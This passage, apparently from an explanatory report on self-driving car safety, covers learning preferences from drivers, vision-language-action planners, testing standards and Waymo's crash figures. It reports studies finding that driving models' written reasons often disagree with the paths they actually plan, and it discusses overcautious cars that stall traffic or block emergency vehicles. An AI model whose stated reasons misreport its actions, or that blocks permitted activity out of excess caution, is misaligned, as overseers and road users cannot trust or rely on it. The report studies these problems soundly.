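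The word "inappropriate" also implies that some assertiveness is appropriate. A car that always waited for a huge gap before changing lanes would often miss its exit. The 16 crashes are also concerning because they happened even though safety operators were there to catch mistakes. Perhaps a lane change can go wrong faster than a person can take over.

### Keeping up with traffic that is speeding

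On many roads most drivers exceed the limit, so a car that obeys it is slower than most of the traffic. Suppose a lane carries 1,500 cars an hour at 65 miles per hour, and a self-driving car keeps to a limit of 55. About 230 cars will catch up with it every hour, and each must slow down or change lanes, which carries some risk. If the self-driving car matched the speed of the traffic, hardly any cars would catch up with it.

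Some old evidence supports this argument. In 1964, the American researcher David Solomon found that cars on main rural roads crashed least often at around the average speed, and more often when they were unusually slow or fast. But some of his slow cars were probably slowing to turn, which is risky at any speed. Craig Kloeden and colleagues reported in 1997 that on Adelaide roads with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of an injury crash roughly doubled for each 5 km/h above the limit. They found no extra risk for cars travelling below it.

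The slower car also has an advantage once something has gone wrong. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car travelling at 55 miles per hour stops in about 55 metres. A car travelling at 65 would still be doing 37 miles per hour at that point. On a 10-mile journey, the faster car arrives one minute and 41 seconds earlier.

In towns, there is much less reason to keep up with traffic. Cars often slow down for junctions and crossings anyway, so drivers expect it, and the people most at risk are on foot. If a child steps out 14.5 metres ahead, a car travelling at 25 mph can stop just in time, but one keeping up with traffic at 30 mph hits the child at 19 mph.

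One self-driving car that matches the speed of the traffic around it makes little difference, but if half the cars on a road do this, they also make speeding more normal and replace slower cars that might have held it back. A fleet that keeps to the limit could reduce speeding, at least on roads with one lane in each direction, where everyone behind has to go at its pace. A company that programs its cars to speed has also decided to break the law on every trip, which is harder to excuse than a driver's momentary lapse.

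The case for exceeding the speed limit is strongest on a busy motorway where the car can't get into a slower lane. A small allowance over the limit might be safer there, but legislators should either set that allowance or raise the limit. On streets with pedestrians, the car should obey the limit and often drive below it.

### What too much caution costs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted RSS to be useful as well as safe, because a very defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. As an example, they describe a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust their speed at all, which in most places would mean waiting a long time.

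When a car waits for a larger gap in traffic, its average wait grows faster than the gap. Suppose a car is joining a road from a side road, and 900 cars an hour pass at random moments. If it needs a gap of 6 seconds, it will wait about 8 seconds on average. If it needs 10 seconds, it will wait about 35, and if it needs 15, about two and a half minutes. By then there will probably be a queue behind it, and some of the drivers may try to get round. Going from 6 seconds to 10 might be worth the extra 27 seconds of waiting, but going from 10 to 15 adds nearly two minutes and probably very little safety.

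A stopped robotaxi can also harm people who never chose to ride in one, for example by delaying an emergency vehicle, as reportedly happened during the San Francisco blackout. A score that counts only the car's own collisions would not include this harm, even if a patient died waiting for an ambulance.

Sudden braking can also cause crashes. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 30 miles per hour brakes at 7 metres per second squared for a shadow, and a person is driving 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the person takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, they will hit the self-driving car at about 15 miles per hour. They were following too closely, but people in both cars could still be hurt. If the self-driving car had braked at 3 instead, the same reaction time and braking by the person behind would have left room to spare. Slowing early and gently is therefore better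 than driving at full speed and relying on emergency braking, both for the child who may be behind a parked car and for the driver behind.

A self-driving car can be hit from behind without having been overcautious. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of such a collision in Atlanta that September. The Waymo was waiting at a red light at 3.46 a.m. when another car moved into its lane and hit it from behind, and a passenger in the Waymo reported moderate injuries. A car programmed to drive less cautiously would also have stopped at that light. Investigators can't work out how many rear-end collisions come from overcaution unless they know why each car had stopped or slowed, and whether a good driver would have done the same.

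## Learning preferences from people and from language models

Engineers who can't write down everything a good driver does can try to have software learn it from people. *Imitation* trains software to copy recorded human driving. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the score that a driver seems to be maximising. *Comparison learning* fits a score to people's choices between two drives. These methods can pick up unstated preferences, but also habits that people wouldn't want in a robotaxi.

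### Copying human drivers

In imitation, a neural network receives the camera images from one moment in a recording and predicts the path the driver took over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the real path, and repeats this for millions of moments. If the recorded drivers usually move over for cyclists, the network learns to move over too, even though no engineer gave it a weight for cyclists.

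Copying human drivers is a good way to learn customs that engineers might not think to write down. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, mention drivers who flash their headlights to let someone merge and use their hazard lights to say thank you. But they object that copying gives engineers no ethical framework. A car that copied human drivers faithfully would also speed and roll through stop signs as they do, and it would pass Black pedestrians more often than white ones, as drivers did in the Portland research.

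Engineers can remove bad examples from the training data. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving model of the same name, reports that people labelling the model's training clips discarded any that showed illegal or unsafe driving. This works well for clips of drivers running red lights, but it is harder with speeding, because discarding every clip that shows it would leave few examples of normal traffic on some motorways.

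Recordings also contain very little difficult driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving logs for rare events, such as a flooded road, a cyclist losing control or furniture in the lane. An automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of those. Roughly one mile in 3,000 remained, so a network could handle all of the remaining miles badly and still have an excellent average across the logs.

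A system trained to copy human drivers also learns little about recovering from its own mistakes. Human drivers seldom drift half a metre towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. Once the system drifts, it is in a situation unlike its training examples, which makes another error more likely.

A network trained to imitate drivers can mistake a side effect for a cause. Suppose it receives the car's recent speed as well as the camera images, and the recorded drivers hold a steady speed 98 per cent of the time. A network that always predicts "same speed as before" will be right that often without using the images. It has learned to rely on the car's previous speed instead of the clear road that led the drivers to keep theirs steady.

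Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found something similar in Alpamayo-1.5, a later Nvidia model. They placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in simulation, and 58.1 per cent of the model's planned paths ran into it. The model had detected the obstacle, since a simple decoder reading its internal data could almost perfectly tell these scenes from otherwise identical ones without it. But in tests on real recordings, removing the car's past motion from the input changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

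The researchers then let the model keep replanning in simulations reconstructed from real roads. In 24 scenes it had to brake for a car stopped ahead. It slowed by about 2 metres per second and hit the car in 13 of the scenes. When the researchers used the stopped car's exact position to push the planned path away from it, the model hit none, so it was capable of braking.

Ordinary tests could easily miss this fault. On real recordings with a stationary object ahead, usually a car parked at the kerb, only 2.5 per cent of the model's plans ran into it. Human drivers rarely get into situations where they must brake for something stationary in their lane, because they avoid them, so the recordings contain few examples to learn from or test on. All 13 collisions were simulated, and a company would normally add separate safety checks before putting such a model on the road.

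### Inferring what a driver wants

*Alpamayo-R1* describes copying as a stand-in for the real aim, which is to maximise whatever the human driver was trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell developed in 1998 according to Quanta Magazine, tries to infer that aim from how the person drives. It expresses the aim as a score, which ordinary reinforcement learning needs from the start to search for the best driving.

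Suppose a driver waits 6 seconds behind a cyclist to pass with an extra metre of room. If the driver's score loses 1 point per second of delay and gains *w* points per metre of room, the wait implies that *w* is more than 6. If the same driver later refuses to wait 20 seconds for an extra metre, *w* is less than 20. Each further choice narrows the range. The planner can then use the score on roads where nobody has recorded a drive, and perhaps when passing someone in a wheelchair.

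Many different scores can fit the same behaviour. A score of zero for everything fits any driving, because then no choice is worse than another. A driver who always slows down outside a school may care about the children or may have noticed that police often park there. If the software settles on the police explanation, it could learn to go faster when no police are there. Engineers can reduce this risk by collecting examples in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, but they have to think of both explanations first.

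The method also assumes that people's actions roughly reflect what they want. Someone who passes a cyclist too closely because they are looking at the radio will seem to place little value on the cyclist's safety. Most versions allow for random mistakes, but many human failings aren't random. Russell told Quanta Magazine that people's behaviour is so far from rational that it could be very hard to reconstruct their true preferences. Preferences also change with mood and circumstances, which a car may not be able to detect.

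### Choosing between two drives

With comparison learning, people only have to recognise good driving, which is easier than doing it. They watch two drives, *A* and *B*, and choose the better one. The usual model of their choices is the logistic formula

probability of choosing *A* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*R*(*A*) − *R*(*B*)))),

where *R* is a drive's score and *e* is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that people will split evenly. If *A* scores 1 point more, it predicts that 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73 per cent, will choose *A*. A difference of 2 points predicts 88 per cent, and a difference of 5 more than 99 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 points to both drives changes nothing.

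Training infers the scores from people's choices. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer a drive that is 10 seconds quicker and otherwise identical, which makes 10 seconds worth 1 point. In another pair, 88 per cent choose a drive that is 10 seconds slower but gives a cyclist an extra metre of room. The metre must be worth 2 points more than the 10 seconds, or 3 points, which equals 30 seconds of delay. Designers who write a reward by hand have to guess how much delay the extra metre is worth.

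However, very different opinions can produce the same 73 per cent result. Everyone might slightly prefer the quicker drive, or 27 per cent of people might strongly dislike it because it makes them carsick. The formula gives both cases the same score, so a fleet tuned to that score could make the same minority ill on every trip. Comparisons are also a poor way to learn about rare dangers, because people can't judge them from a video. Limits on these risks have to come from crash data and deliberate decisions about what is acceptable.

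People can also rank several drives from worst to best. Scott Niekum's group at the University of Texas at Austin developed a method called Bayesian T-REX, which looks for whatever becomes more or less common as the drives get better. Niekum told Quanta Magazine that it can infer the aim of a task without a perfect demonstration. The method also estimates how likely each possible score is. Software that learns this way can do better than the people it learned from, but it may extrapolate too far. If the better drives past a school are all slower, the software might give the highest score to a car that doesn't move.

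### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

In 2017, Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested the common assumption that people want a self-driving car to drive as they do. They recorded people driving in a simulator, then gave them automated drives in several styles, including their own. People tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They usually chose the style they thought was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. Their preferences also varied with the driving situation.

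If this holds on real roads, a car that perfectly copied a passenger's driving would be too aggressive for that passenger. Inverse reinforcement learning could have the same problem, because it would infer the score from the passenger's aggressive driving. Comparison learning should do better, since people choose which drive they would rather have. But the study was small and used a simulator, and few people had ridden in a self-driving car at the time.

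Drivers in the later Talk2Drive tests took over less often when the car adjusted to their requests, which gives some support to the finding that preferences vary. But the tests didn't compare the car's driving style with the drivers' own, so they can't confirm that most people want a car that drives more defensively than they do.

### When a machine should ask

Russell proposes building uncertainty about human preferences into the machine. Quanta Magazine summarises his proposal in three principles: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine has a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

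Russell and his collaborators illustrate this with a game in which a robot can book Harriet an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 points to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking the room without asking gets her 10 points on average. There is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the room, and when she does, it is worth 30 points on average, so asking first gets her 0.6 × 30 = 18 points on average. If the robot had estimated a value between +5 and +15, asking would gain nothing, because she would always say yes.

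This calculation ignores the time Harriet takes to answer. If she loses 2 points for every second of waiting, the robot should ask only if she can answer within 4 seconds. Waiting does much more harm on the road. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 67 metres while its passenger thinks for 5 seconds, so it can't ask whether to brake for someone stepping off the kerb. The passenger may also be asleep, and isn't the right person to decide how much room a cyclist should get. Remote staff may respond slowly or give the wrong answer, as the remote assistant did about the school bus in Austin.

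A car can still ask before it sets off, or when it has stopped and can't tell which entrance the passenger wants. While moving, it can slow down gently or communicate through its movements. Quanta Magazine describes self-driving cars that learned to back up slightly at four-way stops to signal that human drivers could go first.

A car that is wrongly certain the road is clear won't ask about a pedestrian, no matter how unsure it is about its passenger's wishes.

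### Waymo's rated drives

Waymo has released a dataset that combines recorded driving with human judgement. It contains 4,021 clips of rare events, each 20 seconds long. Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to choose three possible paths at a critical moment and score each from 0 to 10. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

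These deductions are themselves a value judgement. Under the basic rules, a path whose only fault is a near miss would score 8, the same as one with needless braking and slow progress. A serious collision would probably break several rules and score much lower, but that depends on the rater.

Software earns a high *Rater Feedback Score* by planning a path close to one that the raters liked. At speeds above about 25 miles per hour, a plan gets full marks if it is within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise of that path after three seconds, and within 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. These margins are so wide that if the best path passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, a plan that hits the cyclist could also get full marks. The score never falls below 4, so a plan that closely follows a path rated 0 gets the same score as one far from any path the raters considered.

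The ratings still measure something that similarity to recorded driving does not. Across 19 entries to Waymo's public challenge, how closely a planned path matched the recorded car's path was only loosely related to its rating. WayNet, for example, was among the closest to the recordings but had one of the lower ratings.

The ratings can also train a planner. Two entries, AutoVLA and Poutine, started from similar language models and then used reinforcement learning. AutoVLA was rewarded for staying close to the recorded drive, and it scored 7.56. Poutine was rewarded according to the Rater Feedback Score, and it scored 7.99, the highest of the entries with detailed reports. It had few ratings to learn from, because Waymo had released them for only 479 clips. Poutine also used different driving data, so the ratings may not explain the whole difference. Both results are *open-loop*, meaning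 the software planned a path but never drove it.

### Borrowing knowledge from text and images

A driving fleet may record very few sofas in the road, but the internet has many pictures and descriptions of sofas. Designers of vision-language-action models try to use this general knowledge by starting with a network trained on text and images, then training it further on driving.

Alpamayo-R1 starts from a model that Nvidia trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. Nvidia then trained it on recordings from its 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries, including 700,000 clips with a short written reason for what the driver did. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, wrote many of these reasons, and a language model also graded the reasons Alpamayo-R1 gave during later training. Some of the preferences it learned therefore come from a language model's inferences about why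 people drive as they do.

One example in *Alpamayo-R1* is a construction site that the car approaches on a wet road, behind a red car. The model goes from images to movement like this:

1. It converts the camera images into tokens, which a language model can process in the same way as pieces of words, and adds the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a reason. An early version wrote that the car was following the red car and had nothing to react to. After further training, it wrote that the car was nudging to the right to avoid the construction barriers.
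3. A second network turns this information into 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a *curvature*, or how tightly the car turns. To move over by 1 metre in 3 seconds at 22 miles per hour, for example, the car would follow a very gentle curve to the right, with a radius of about 225 metres, and then a matching one to the left.
4. A controller steers the car along the resulting path.

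General knowledge matters most when the model writes its reason. People know that a row of cones closes off the space behind it, but a car that treats cones and barriers only as solid objects can avoid hitting them and still drive through a gap into the roadworks.

Training a model to drive can also damage the knowledge it started with. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about what was affecting a car's behaviour. In one scene, a green light lets the car proceed, a pedestrian by the crossing would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than general-purpose models built on the same language model. An AI model drafted the questions from scene descriptions that people had checked,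 so some answers may be debatable. That is unlikely to explain a 34-point gap.

### Simulation results and a brief road test

Nvidia compared Alpamayo-R1, which outputs written reasons as well as a path, with a version trained to output only a path. Both planned six possible paths for each difficult recording, and the researchers measured how far the closest of the six was from the path the human driver took. The average distance was 0.87 metres with written reasons and 0.99 metres without, an improvement of 12 per cent.

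The models then drove in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, in which the other road users followed their recorded movements and did not react to the car:

| Result | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Came too close to another road user | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between incidents, ignoring encounters that weren't the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

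The model with written reasons seems to have stayed on the road better. Nvidia also advertises a 25 per cent reduction in close encounters, but that amounts to about one scenario in 75, well within the margin of error. The distance between incidents hardly changed once the researchers excluded encounters that were not the car's fault.

Rewarding safety directly had a larger effect on close encounters. In a separate test of a small version of the model, further training that included a safety reward cut their rate from 6.9 to 3.7 per cent.

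There is much less evidence from real roads. Nvidia put the model in a test car and reports that it drove through city streets without human intervention. The company shows the car stopping for a red light at one junction and turning after the light changed, but doesn't give the mileage or number of trips. The test shows that the model can run fast enough to drive a real car, but gives almost no evidence of how often it would crash. Waymo has far more road experience, and its cars use a vision-language model for unusual scenes, but its published safety figures don't show how much that model contributes to safety.

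### Does the written reason control the car?

When a car's software writes "slowing for a pedestrian", that may not be why the car slowed, though passengers and crash investigators will naturally assume it is. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes that the right side of the lane is closed, so the car will slow down and steer slightly left. Yet the model's planned path continues straight ahead at the same speed.

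Wagner and colleagues tested 10 models on rare driving scenarios. Depending on the model, the text and the path disagreed on at least one action in 50 to 97 per cent of scenarios. For the best planner, Nvidia's Alpamayo 2, they matched completely in only 14 per cent. This standard is strict, since one mismatch among several steering and speed actions counts as a failure. On average, 56 per cent of Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched.

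For eight of the models, the text was usually better than the path, and they scored higher when the researchers had a simple program carry out the written actions instead of the planned path. The two Alpamayo models scored lower this way, so their paths may have been better for not following the text. The test was open-loop, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the cars had carried on driving.

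Removing the written reasoning had little effect. Alpamayo 2 scored 5.06 out of 10 with its reasoning and 5.10 when the researchers hid the reasoning from the part that plans the path. *Alpamayo-R1* had reported a benefit from written reasons, but it compared models trained with and without them, while Wagner and colleagues removed the text from a model already trained on it. Perhaps writing reasons during training teaches a network what to look for, so that it no longer needs the text afterward. The earlier *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) found only minor changes when it removed reasoning, but large drops in planning scores when it removed information about the car's motion and route.

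In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the models' reasoning text as well as removing it. In two of the four models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless filler changed the path nearly five times as much as changing its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to the meaning. Rewriting its decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved the path by up to a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. The researchers treat this as a weak effect, but a small effect would be expected, because a nudge should move a car by only a metre or so, while blanking the cameras hides the entire road.

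The results of their left-right test are harder to dismiss. Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had stated in only 71 of 155 cases, about what chance would give, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. The gap may partly reflect different kinds of movement, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that many of them were full turns. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's text is not a reliable guide to which way the car will go.

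Cercola and colleagues found the same weak connection in braking. When they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of Alpamayo-1.5's texts that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

An investigator should therefore treat the text as a clue to what the software detected, and check it against the path, the sensor data and what the software does when someone changes the scene. Engineers can also train the software to make its text agree with its path. When Nvidia rewarded Alpamayo-R1 only for the quality of its reasoning, Nvidia's measure of agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised it to 0.85. But Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning and still did badly on left and right, so a high score on a developer's own measure isn't enough to show that the text and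 path agree.

### Delay and invented objects

Writing out a reason before planning a path slows the car's response. On a powerful graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 takes 29 milliseconds to plan a path without a written reason and 99 milliseconds with one. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 0.4 metres in the shorter time and 1.3 metres in the longer. The delay is acceptable only because the reason is about 40 tokens long, or a sentence or two. At the same rate, 400 tokens would take 0.7 seconds, and the car would travel more than 9 metres in that time. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these designs, concludes that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

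Designers can keep the model's written reasoning short, reserve it for unusual scenes, or train the model to reason internally. Internal reasoning is faster but leaves no text to check. Waymo avoids some of the delay by using a fast system for ordinary driving and a slower one for unusual scenes. The fast system must still recognise which scenes are unusual and keep the car safe while the slower one works.

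*Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that these models, which are trained to write likely sentences, may also name a cause that isn't in the scene. If "slowing for a pedestrian" often follows "approaching a crossing" in the training text, a model may write it even when the crossing is empty.

Manalu and colleagues digitally removed objects that three of the models had given as reasons for their actions, such as a stopped truck. The models then wrote new reasons, and none described the missing object as present. This tests whether a model detects that an object is gone, but it doesn't measure how often a model will report something that was never there, such as a pedestrian on an empty road.

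For now, the planned path depends only weakly on the text, which gives some accidental protection against errors in the text. When Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models' text nonsensical, the planned paths became only moderately worse. If engineers make the path follow the text more closely, an invented pedestrian could make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. The software would then need to check each object in its text against the cameras, radar and lidar before acting on it, while still responding to a real pedestrian whom only one sensor had detected.

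## Testing for common sense and judging overall safety

However a company teaches its cars to drive, somebody has to decide whether they drive well enough. In Britain, a learner's practical test includes about 40 minutes on the road, or about 13 miles at 20 miles per hour. Waymo searched its driving logs and found rare events, such as furniture in the lane, in only about one mile in 3,000. At that rate, fewer than one learner in 200 would encounter such an event during the test. Examiners can accept this because they assume that anyone old enough to drive can already recognize a sofa and knows that children run after balls.

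### Tests that don't presume common sense

In *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) argue that we probably shouldn't make this assumption about cars. They want regulators to make common sense an integral part of testing the rules of the road, according to Perceptive Automata's *Co-Founder Dr. Sam Anthony and Colleagues Publish Paper Outlining Common Sense Rules* (2021). An earlier paper, *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, dismissed puzzles about whom a car should kill as too contrived to guide engineering or policy.

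The proposal has six criteria, which Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles* lists as safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means treating situations alike if they seem alike, and "explainable" means that people can follow the cause and effect. The proposal is only an outline, so the tests in this table are illustrations:

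| Criterion | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Safe | A child runs out from behind a van. Does the car stop, and if not, how fast does it hit her? |
| Predictable | People watch the start of a manoeuvre. Can they guess what the car will do next? |
| Reasonable | A plastic bag drifts across the lane. Does the car keep going? |
| Uniform | The same cyclist appears in different clothes. Does the car always leave the same room? |
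| Comfortable | How hard does the car brake and corner on a routine trip? |
| Explainable | The car stops unexpectedly. Can engineers find the cause and confirm it by changing the scene? |

The criteria can conflict. A car whose lidar detects a child behind a hedge should slow down, even if a bystander can't tell the street from one where the car kept its speed. The researchers don't expect every answer to be simply right or wrong. In remarks quoted by Gaskell, they suggest a "hierarchy of preferences", such as safety, then road rules, then traffic flow, and say a car must also know when to break the rules and by how much.

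Passing each scene once wouldn't show much. If a car gets through 300 independent versions of a scene without a mistake, an examiner can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of them. But a fleet that met 1,000 school buses a day and failed 1 per cent of the time would illegally pass ten a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 faultless trials, so most would have to be simulated. The examiner would also have to repeat the tests after major software updates and keep the scenes secret so that companies couldn't train their cars to pass them.

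Somebody must also set the pass mark. De Freitas and colleagues link driving behaviour to technical, regulatory and social groups, and passengers and other road users must be able to rely on the result. Companies know best what their cars can do, but they benefit from an easy test. Several of the researchers had industry ties, including Emilio Frazzoli, a co-founder of nuTonomy, and Sam Anthony of Perceptive Automata. It seems best for engineers to design the test scenes and for a public regulator to set the pass marks after finding out which behaviour people accept.

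### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has begun to write such a standard into law. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (*Statement of safety principles*, 2024) requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". British law already holds human drivers to this standard, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

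The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). They include obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, responding early to hazards, adapting to the weather and behaving in ways that other people understand. The draft also covers smooth driving, but it has no separate principles for explainability or passenger wellbeing, because the government thinks other parts of the regulations can deal with them better.

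A careful and competent driver is better than an average one, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence still thought this standard was too low for machines that never tire. The government replies that nobody has defined a higher one, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard, and that requiring more would delay any safety benefits.

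The draft sets no numerical target, such as half as many collisions as human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they have met one. Suppose a pilot fleet drives 500,000 miles in a year, and human drivers average two injury crashes over that distance. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have no injury crashes in about one year out of seven, so a year without any would be only weak evidence that the fleet was safer than they are.

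Officials plan to assess self-driving cars by examining how they drive. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the framework its examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

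The government expects that if cars drive carefully and competently when it authorises them, the fleet will be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This is the weakest step in its argument, because a software update can change how a car drives after authorisation. A Waymo could have satisfied an examiner in July 2025 and then, after an update that August, driven past a stopped school bus. The Act does let regulators monitor cars after authorisation, and it requires the transport secretary to report on their performance every year.

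The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) said the final statement would go before Parliament in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework to be ready by late 2027.

### When a sensible driver breaks a rule

Requiring a car to be "careful" doesn't settle whether it may ever break a traffic law. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that it may do so only when necessary to avoid a collision. He and collaborators at Ford base this rule on the *duty of care* that drivers owe other road users, which they derive from traffic laws, appeal court decisions and jury instructions. A car may therefore cross a double yellow line to miss a cyclist if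 nothing is coming the other way, but it may not speed just because other drivers do.

If the other lane is occupied, the car must stay out of it and do everything else it physically can to avoid the cyclist. Gerdes objects to shifting the danger to people who have done nothing wrong, even if the car predicts they would be hurt less. He also doubts that a car could make such predictions reliably in the time available.

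His rule is easier to program than a general instruction to be sensible, and Ford was using the work to write engineering requirements. But some of those requirements, such as driving at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, still require difficult judgement. Read strictly, the rule could also leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry on a road with a solid centre line, because the car can avoid a collision by waiting. Britain's Highway Code has an exception for passing stationary vehicles, but no code covers every such case.

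Gibea and Uszkai would give cars more freedom. They borrow Aristotle's term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and define *driving phronesis* as the ability to make decisions that fit the context, using knowledge gained from experience. In their view, when a situation arises that the rules didn't anticipate, a good driver usually follows the rules anyway, while a wise driver works out what the rules are for. A wise driver from Bucharest, where people have to pull away and merge quickly, would drive more gently in Thessaloniki because its streets are full of mopeds.

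One of their examples is a junction in Bucharest where the official lane markings cause long queues. Drivers going straight or left have an informal agreement to drive over a painted island, which frees a lane for those turning right. Gibea and Uszkai think this is wise. Gerdes would forbid a self-driving car from joining in, because nobody needs to cross the island to avoid a collision. The British draft would also count against joining in. De Freitas and colleagues might allow it, since they accept some rule-breaking for practical reasons.

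Gibea and Uszkai say that the drivers who cross the island endanger nobody, but they give no crash figures. A visiting driver or a pedestrian may not know about the agreement. The best solution would be for the city to repaint the junction. It eventually made a similar change in their other example, putting up a barrier that gave the turning lane to drivers who had seemed to be jumping a queue for a right turn but were using the road more efficiently. Until a city acts, a robotaxi company should probably keep to the markings and report the problem, because its cars would repeat any mistaken exception thousands of times.

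Gibea and Uszkai argue that a machine can't be wise in Aristotle's sense because it doesn't act for reasons of its own. They propose training cars to copy an idealised version of the median driver in each place, with advice from groups such as cyclists and pedestrians. This would avoid copying every local bad habit, but somebody would still have to decide which habits are wise. They haven't yet built or tested such a car, so their proposal is more useful for suggesting test scenes than for deciding whether a car passes.

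### What people judge when they watch a drive

Regulators have to ask the public what it thinks is sensible, and the answers can depend on how they ask. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) studied how people judge ordinary traffic incidents in *Goodness behind a wheel*. Each scene varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed a traffic rule, and whether there was a collision. In one, a caring or abusive parent is rushing a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The child then arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash.

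The first experiment involved 457 professional ethicists, after the researchers had excluded 339 others for incomplete or uniform answers or as suspected bots. Each judged two scenes, either as text or as video. In the second, 146 students watched 15 clips on a 360-degree screen. Everyone rated how morally acceptable the driver's conduct was, from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points each feature added to the average rating (for the students, their personal ratings):

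| Feature | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good character instead of bad | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| Rule kept instead of broken | −1.4 | +1.7 | +0.9 |
| No collision instead of a collision | +2.0 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

Ethicists who read the scenes gave higher ratings to drivers who broke a rule than to drivers who kept it, while ethicists who watched the scenes did the opposite. The researchers have no compelling explanation, but they suggest that readers may have dismissed the violations as minor. Regulators who want opinions about driving should therefore show people the driving, as Motional's researchers did when they asked a crowd to compare simulated drives.

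Character had the largest effect in the videos, but this may not apply to self-driving cars. All the drivers were human, and the bad ones were extreme, such as an abusive parent or a man who was violent towards animals. A self-driving car can't show character in these ways. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that gentle braking and courtesy at junctions could serve as substitutes, but they didn't test this.

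They also found that an ethicist's preferred moral theory made no significant difference to how the ethicist weighed the three features. They take this as a sign that self-driving cars could follow shared ethical judgements, which goes a little too far because people can disagree for reasons unrelated to moral theory. Two ethicists who both care most about consequences might still disagree about whether speeding up at a yellow light is acceptable.

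### The case for counting injuries

Behaviour tests and opinion studies are indirect evidence of safety. Many people would say that what matters is how often cars hurt someone. The latest comparison from Waymo covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. (The totals in the first two rows below follow from Waymo's published percentages.)

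| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury when one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It estimates the figures for human drivers from police records and mileage in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways for both, so it doesn't cover the freeway construction zones that later caused Waymo trouble.

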